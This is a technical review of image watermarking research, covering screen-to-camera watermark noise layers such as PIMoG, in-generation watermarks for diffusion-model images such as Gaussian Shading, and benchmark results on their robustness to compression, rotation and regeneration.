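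Engineers call a distortion a black box when they can feed images through it and see the results but have no formula for it. Fang, Zhang, Chang and others addressed such distortions at the AAAI conference in 2023 with a flow-based watermark and an invertible noise layer. Each step of a flow-based network can be undone exactly, so one network can run in both directions. In the same year, Fang, Zhang, Yu and others presented DeNoL, whose noise layer learns from a small number of samples. DeNoL targets the damage that occurs when an image passes from one medium to another, such as from a screen to a camera.

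The most direct way to learn the distortion is to train a network on many pairs of images, each an original and a photo of it on a screen. Eric Wengrowski and Kristin Dana did this in 2019 with 1.9 terabytes of data. Someone has to straighten every photo and align it with its original, and according to Wu and colleagues, networks trained this way often do badly with devices missing from the training data.

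*Sim-to-Real* avoids the alignment by learning only the difference between simulated photos and real ones. PIMoG's noise layer first distorts an image, and a second network then adjusts the result to look more like a real photo. During the second network's training, a third network learns to distinguish its output from real photos of screens, and a further penalty keeps the picture's content from changing. The real photos don't have to show the same pictures as the simulated ones. The team took 900 photos with each of three combinations of phone and screen, at distances of 20 to 30 cm and from nine directions.

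The team also offers what it calls a feasibility proof. It assumes that both the simulation and a real photo multiply the image by something and add something:

simulated photo = k₁ × original + n₁

real photo = k₂ × original + n₂

Then some k and n exist for which

real photo = k × simulated photo + n

The claim is true, but it shows only that a correction exists if the assumption holds, not that a network will find it from unmatched photos. Blur mixes pixels and perspective moves them, so neither fits the assumption in this simple form. The evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

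### How far a simple simulation goes

To compare noise layers fairly, Wu and colleagues trained the same watermarking network, with 64 bits in 128 × 128 pixels, against each one. They then photographed 100 watermarked images from 30 cm. They also tried each simulation as the starting point for the learned correction. The table gives bit error rates at 0°, 20° and 40°, from the version that Wu and colleagues presented at AAAI in 2026. (The preprint has 2.0% instead of 2.1% for the corrected PIMoG layer.)

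| Simulation | On its own | With learned correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StegaStamp | 5.5%, 7.1%, 7.3% | 2.4%, 3.7%, 7.1% |
| PIMoG | 6.2%, 8.8%, 9.5% | 2.1%, 3.3%, 6.0% |
| SSDS | 5.1%, 6.0%, 7.6% | 5.0%, 8.1%, 10.6% |

On its own, PIMoG's layer has the most errors at every angle. At 0°, though, it has only about 70 more wrong bits than SSDS, out of 6,400 tested for each figure, and two or three unreadable photos could produce that difference. At 40° the gap is about 120 bits, in the direction one would expect if grayscale deviation matters at steep angles. StegaStamp's layer did a little better than PIMoG's partly because its watermark was stronger, with a PSNR 1.5 dB lower.

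The learned correction removed two thirds of PIMoG's bit errors in photos taken at 0° and more than a third at 40°, with a slightly higher PSNR. The four distortions therefore leave out effects that matter for decoding. Even so, without an error-correcting code, the corrected version would deliver only about a quarter of 64-bit messages intact at 0°.

PIMoG's layer was still a much better starting point than the more detailed SSDS, which gained nothing from the correction at 0° and got worse at an angle. This may be because SSDS darkens the image so much that the second network has more to undo. PIMoG's simplicity alone can't explain the difference, since StegaStamp's long chain worked nearly as well as PIMoG's short one. The team also had to rebuild SSDS because its code was not public, so their copy may have been faulty. But Liao and another team member had co-written SSDS, which makes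 a serious mistake less likely.

Training on unmatched photos also worked better than training on matched ones. Wu and colleagues trained a version on 900 original images, each aligned with an iPhone 13 photo of it on an Envision monitor. Its bit error rate was 3.8% at 0° and 7.9% at 40°, compared with 2.2% and 4.9% for the version trained on unmatched photos from the same devices. (Another table in the paper gives 1.6% and 5.1% for the unmatched version, which seem to be for a different pair of devices.) The matched version also had to learn the whole distortion without PIMoG, so the test does not isolate the effect of matching. Training on one combination of devices and testing on another made no clear difference, with error rates between 1.6% and 2.6% at 0° for all nine combinations.

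*NiMark* compares noise layers without watermark strength affecting the result, because its system never changes the image. The system's error rate on real photos was 2.55% when it was trained with StegaStamp's noise layer, 1.96% with SSDS, 1.26% with PIMoG and 0.62% with Sim-to-Real. The lowest rate, 0.46%, came from the team's own layer, which uses the same four kinds of distortion as PIMoG with different settings. PIMoG's short list of distortions therefore beat the longer lists in StegaStamp and SSDS, and the team's version of it also beat Sim-to-Real, which had learned from real photos. The team had good reason to tune its own layer more carefully than the others, and the noise layer in this system trains a network that repairs photos, not an encoder. Still, the result favours PIMoG's claim and suggests that the strength of each distortion matters at least as much as the number of them.

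### Partial photos and unaltered images

In all these tests, the photo shows the whole image. When Ma and colleagues retrained PIMoG and StegaStamp on simulated partial photos, accuracy stayed below 60%, because the decoder had no way to locate the fragment within the image. Their own system, RoPaSS, builds reference points into the watermark. The encoder produces a pattern of 32 × 32 pixels, and the software fills a 128 × 128 image with 16 copies, mirrored so that they create nine points of symmetry. Three further networks isolate the faint watermark in the photo, find these points and calculate how to straighten and position the fragment. For training, Ma and colleagues reused PIMoG's noise layer, which they considered the best simulation available. RoPaSS read 93.6% of its 30 bits correctly from photos showing half of the image, and 85.6% from photos showing 30%. With half of the image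 visible, accuracy was 86% to 90% at angles of up to 30° and 69% to 78% at 40°. At 93.6%, only about one message in seven would arrive without an error, so RoPaSS needs error correction even more than PIMoG does.

*NiMark*, by Wu and colleagues, embeds nothing in the image. Its encoder turns features of the image and a 1,024-bit message into two grids of zeros and ones, then combines them with the XOR operation, which gives 1 where the two differ and 0 where they agree. The owner stores the result as a key, and the decoder needs both the key and a photo of the image to recover the message. XOR blocks gradients much as JPEG's rounding does, so training uses a smooth approximation of it to compute them. When the team replaced XOR with ordinary network layers, the error rate was zero even with a photo of the wrong image, because the network had copied the message into the key. With XOR, the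 wrong image gives close to 50% errors, while the right one gives 0.46% from straight ahead and at most 1.3% at sideways angles of up to 60°. Because the image is unchanged, every employee sees identical pixels. A leaked photo can help to show who owns the picture but not whose screen it came from, so *NiMark* can't serve the purpose that motivated the 2019 scheme.

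## Watermarks for AI-generated images, 2024 to 2026

A company that runs an AI image generator can use a watermark for detection (establishing that an image came from its generator) or attribution (identifying the user who made it). The acceptable amount of error differs greatly between the two tasks.

For detection, the generator can put the same message into every image. Suppose the message has 30 bits, and the company accepts an image as its own if at least 26 of them match. Reading an unmarked image gives what amounts to 30 coin tosses, so the chance that it passes is

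[C(30, 26) + C(30, 27) + … + C(30, 30)] / 2³⁰ = 31,931 / 1,073,741,824

or about 3 in 100,000. At PIMoG's original 97% bit accuracy, which delivers only about 40% of messages intact, a marked image passes about 99.8% of the time, again assuming independent errors. (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, compared this kind of calculation with readings from 100,000 unmarked photos, using a 100-bit watermark, and found only slight differences in the detection rate.)

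For attribution, the company gives each user a different message, compares the bits from a suspicious image with all of them and picks the closest. Each additional user adds another chance of a false match. With 1,000 users and the same threshold of 26 bits, about 3% of unmarked images would match a user, and with a million users nearly all of them would. A 30-bit message is too short for a million users, because even if the company required all 30 bits to match, about one unmarked image in 1,000 would still match someone. With 256 bits, the company could require 184 matches, or 72%, and would wrongly name a user for about one unmarked image in a million.

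### From post-hoc marks to marks in the noise

MBRS and PIMoG can watermark a generated image after it is made, just as they watermark a photo. *Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) names DwtDct, DwtDctSvd and RivaGAN, but neither MBRS nor PIMoG, as post-hoc watermarks that Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, has officially used.

Researchers have tested MBRS on generated images in the laboratory. In *SynTag* (2025), its bit accuracy was 71% to 72% under distortions such as noise and heavy JPEG compression, and 85% under rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing. The 85% figure is surprisingly high, since MBRS performed poorly under geometric changes in other tests. *Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking* (2025) attributes that weakness to inadequate training, so the SynTag team may have retrained the network.

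The USTC group moved the watermark into the generator for two main reasons. A post-hoc mark alters a finished picture, which can lower its quality. A mark that shapes the picture from the start is tied to its content, so it should be harder to remove. Yang and colleagues also saw drawbacks in other teams' earlier in-generation watermarks. Stable Signature requires extra training of part of the generator. Tree-Ring puts a pattern of rings into the random noise from which generation starts, which makes the noise less random.

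The team's own measurements only partly support the argument about quality. The team used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones; lower is better. Images with the three post-hoc marks scored 24.2 to 25.0, slightly better than the 25.2 for unmarked images. The marked images scored slightly worse on a measure of how well the image matches the user's prompt.

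### How Gaussian Shading works

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, typically over a few dozen steps, until a picture emerges. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which has 16,384 numbers for a 512 × 512 pixel image, and a final network expands the result into pixels. The software normally draws each starting number at random from a bell curve centred on zero. Gaussian Shading leaves the model untouched and changes only how the software picks these numbers.

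1. The software copies each of the message's 256 bits 64 times, which gives one bit for each starting number.
2. It encrypts the copies with ChaCha20, a cipher that uses a secret key to produce a long random-looking string of bits and combines it with the data. Zeros and ones are now equally likely, and the repetition no longer shows.
3. For each encrypted 1, it draws a starting number from the positive half of the bell curve, and for each 0, from the negative half.
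4. The model turns the noise into a picture as usual.
5. To read the message, the software compresses the picture again and runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting numbers. Their signs give the encrypted bits. After decryption, a majority vote among the 64 copies decides each bit of the message.

The formula for the third step is

z = Φ⁻¹((u + b) / 2)

where b is the encrypted bit, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ gives the point on the bell curve below which a certain share of values lies. If u is 0.5, a 1 gives z = 0.67 and a 0 gives z = −0.67. Since both bits are equally likely, the two halves add up to the original curve, and a single starting number reveals nothing about whether the image has a watermark.

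The backward run, called inversion, is only approximate, partly because whoever checks an image seldom knows the prompt, so the team inverts with an empty prompt. The repetition corrects many of the errors. If 30% of the signs come back wrong at random, the majority vote still gets fewer than one message bit in 1,000 wrong.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 images with nine distortions, including JPEG compression at Q = 25, blur, noise and a large change in brightness. The table shows how accuracy falls as the message gets longer and the number of copies shrinks.

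| Message | Copies of each bit | Bit accuracy, undamaged | Average bit accuracy, nine distortions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 bits | 256 | 100.00% | 99.59% |
| 256 bits | 64 | 99.99% | 97.24% |
| 1,024 bits | 16 | 99.85% | 87.69% |
| 4,096 bits | 4 | 94.13% | 73.02% |

They chose a 256-bit watermark. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the method detected 99.6% to 99.8% of damaged images, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion. Tree-Ring detected about 90%, RivaGAN 70% and Stable Signature 50%.

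At 97.24% bit accuracy, fewer than one 256-bit message in 1,000 would be recovered without an error, assuming independent errors. Attribution still works because the right user's message is by far the closest to the recovered one. In a test with 10,000 images and a million registered users, the team traced almost every image to the right user under seven of the nine distortions. Under the brightness change, the success rate was 95.47%.

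### What "performance-lossless" means

Yang and colleagues call their watermark performance-lossless, meaning that no program running in a reasonable time can tell marked images from ordinary ones noticeably better than by guessing. PSNR does not apply because there is no cover image to compare with.

Their proof works by contradiction. Suppose a program could tell the two kinds of image apart. Anyone could then use a string of bits to choose the starting noise, generate an image, and run the program on the image to learn whether the bits came from ChaCha20 or were truly random. Cryptographers believe that telling these apart is infeasible, so no such program exists, provided that the cipher is secure and the key stays secret.

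The proof also assumes a new key for every image. With one fixed key, all of a user's images would start from noise with the same 16,384 signs. Each image would look normal on its own, but together they would vary less than they should.

The measurements agree with the theory. The team's marked images had an FID of 25.20, compared with 25.23 for unmarked ones, a difference well within what chance would produce. Abud and colleagues, who had no part in developing the method, measured 25.17 and 25.27.

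None of this guarantees robustness or prevents forgery. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run the model backwards could make harmful content appear to come from an innocent user. They therefore assume that the operator keeps the model private and checks all watermarks itself.

### Keys

Using a separate key for every image is awkward because whoever checks an image must first find the right key. *Gaussian Shading++* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement by splitting the starting numbers into two halves. One half carries a random seed, a short string of bits that differs for each image. The other carries the message, encrypted using the seed and a fixed private key. An error-correcting code protects the seed, and its output looks random even though its key never changes.

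The main result of Gaussian Shading++ is a proof that marked images remain indistinguishable from ordinary ones under a single fixed key, though the proof needs more cryptographic assumptions than the original Gaussian Shading did. Gaussian Shading++ also improves the vote by giving more weight to numbers far from zero, whose signs are less likely to have flipped. The original counts only signs, so a number barely above zero has as much weight as a large one.

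An optional digital signature makes forgery harder and lets outsiders check a watermark. To check one, they need the operator to give them the means to run the model backwards, which the 2024 paper advised operators to protect.

### Errors in the backward run

*CoSDA* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2025), a joint NUS and USTC paper, traces inversion errors to two sources. The first is a mismatch between generation, which follows the user's prompt, and inversion, which uses an empty one. The second is damage to the image, such as JPEG compression.

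To reduce the mismatch, CoSDA mixes 80% of the usual noise estimate with 20% of an estimate made with an empty prompt at each generation step. To counter the damage, it trains a small network on pairs of damaged and undamaged examples to restore the recovered noise. In a test of only 50 images, the mixture lowered the inversion error with little effect on image quality. Because the mixture changes how the model generates images, the proof that marked images look like the original model's no longer applies.

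In *FARI* (2026), Yang, Fang and colleagues, all at USTC, argue that damage to the image matters far more than errors in the inversion. If so, a long, precise inversion is largely wasted effort, so they replaced the usual 50 steps with one.

A single step also makes it practical to train the watermark reader against damage, as MBRS and PIMoG do with their decoders, because training through 50 steps would take too much memory. For each training example, FARI generates an image from random noise, damages the image and trains the model to recover the original noise in one step. One step is enough partly because the path from image back to noise is straighter than the path from noise to image, so a straight line approximates it better.

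After about 20 minutes of training on one graphics card, FARI read watermarks more robustly than 50-step inversion did. It is slightly less precise on undamaged images, but the authors report that this has a negligible effect on reading the message. The training changes only a small set of added weights, which the software switches off during generation, so FARI, unlike CoSDA, leaves the generated images unchanged.

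### Rotation and other geometric changes

The original Gaussian Shading tests covered nine distortions, none of them a rotation. According to *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (2026), evaluations of in-generation watermarks largely ignore geometric changes such as rotation. These changes move the watermark without removing it, so the software assigns the recovered signs to the wrong bits.

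*SynTag* reports that under five geometric changes, including a 30° rotation and a 50-pixel shift, plain Gaussian Shading read 63% of bits correctly and detected at most 2% of marked images. With SynTag added, it read 94% of bits correctly and detected 98% to 99% of marked images.

SynTag retrains the network that produces the final pixels to add a faint template to the picture. Any geometric change to the picture also changes the template, which a second network uses to estimate the change. The software reverses the estimated change, then tries small adjustments in case the estimate was slightly off. In a test with four geometric changes, the correction alone raised detection from 1.6% to 76.3%, and the adjustments raised it to 99.0%. Trying many adjustments gives unmarked images more chances to match, but in a test of 1,000 unmarked images, none matched as many as 80% of the bits.

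With SynTag, Gaussian Shading is no longer training-free or provably lossless, because the template changes the pixels. The FID stayed about the same, at 25.21.

### The WARP benchmark

Abud and colleagues ran the WARP benchmark at Russian institutions, including Moscow State University. They tested 32 watermarking methods (26 post-hoc and six in-generation) against 34 attacks, using 1,000 images each from the COCO and DiffusionDB datasets.

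Regeneration, in which a generative model redraws the image, did the most damage to post-hoc marks. Across 24 methods, it caused an average BER of 37% on the smallest images and 31% on the largest, compared with 20% and 7% for JPEG compression at Q = 50. Large images help against JPEG because most decoders shrink the picture before reading it, which smooths out fine damage. They help much less against regeneration, which changes the content itself. Some regenerated images also scored very well for visual quality, so the attack does not always spoil the picture.

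Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, another in-generation mark, were among the methods that held up best, but Gaussian Shading can still fail under strong regeneration. In the SynTag tests, detection for the combined system fell from 98% under mild regeneration to 58% under a stronger version and zero under the strongest. The strongest version also changed the picture a great deal, with a PSNR of only 15 dB between the watermarked and redrawn images.

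WARP's main detection score favours long messages. It allows one false alarm in 10,000, so a 30-bit message such as PIMoG's can have at most four wrong bits (13%), while Gaussian Shading's 256-bit message can have about 38% of its bits wrong and still be detected. But message length cannot explain the results under regeneration, because some of the post-hoc methods carry 256 bits or more, and regeneration moved bit accuracy towards chance for the great majority of post-hoc marks.

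Rotation by an angle such as 30° also caused many methods that worked well under compression and noise to fail. Methods with a built-in way to find the original alignment did better.

Abud and colleagues also applied a second watermark on top of the first, using each post-hoc method in turn. PIMoG was one of the four that did the most damage to other marks, probably because it changes the image relatively strongly. It erased the mark left by DWT-DCT-SVD, a classical method that had little effect on PIMoG's mark. Most neural post-hoc methods use no key, and applying the same method twice erased the first message. MBRS and PIMoG have no key either, so they presumably share this weakness. A second, post-hoc mark had almost no effect on five of the six in-generation marks.

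### Photographs and existing images

Abud and colleagues recommend in-generation watermarks wherever the production process allows them, which excludes many images. The generator's operator has to add the mark, so the method doesn't cover generators whose operators choose not to, or people who run an openly available model themselves. Gaussian Shading also cannot mark a photograph, scanned document or other existing picture, because it needs to choose the noise from which the image is generated. A company that wants to trace leaked photos of its screens still needs a post-hoc watermark.

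The group has also worked on protecting those. DERO, presented at ACM Multimedia in 2024, is a post-hoc watermark designed to survive erasure by diffusion models. It was not among the 32 methods in WARP, so the benchmark does not show how far DERO narrows the gap with Gaussian Shading.
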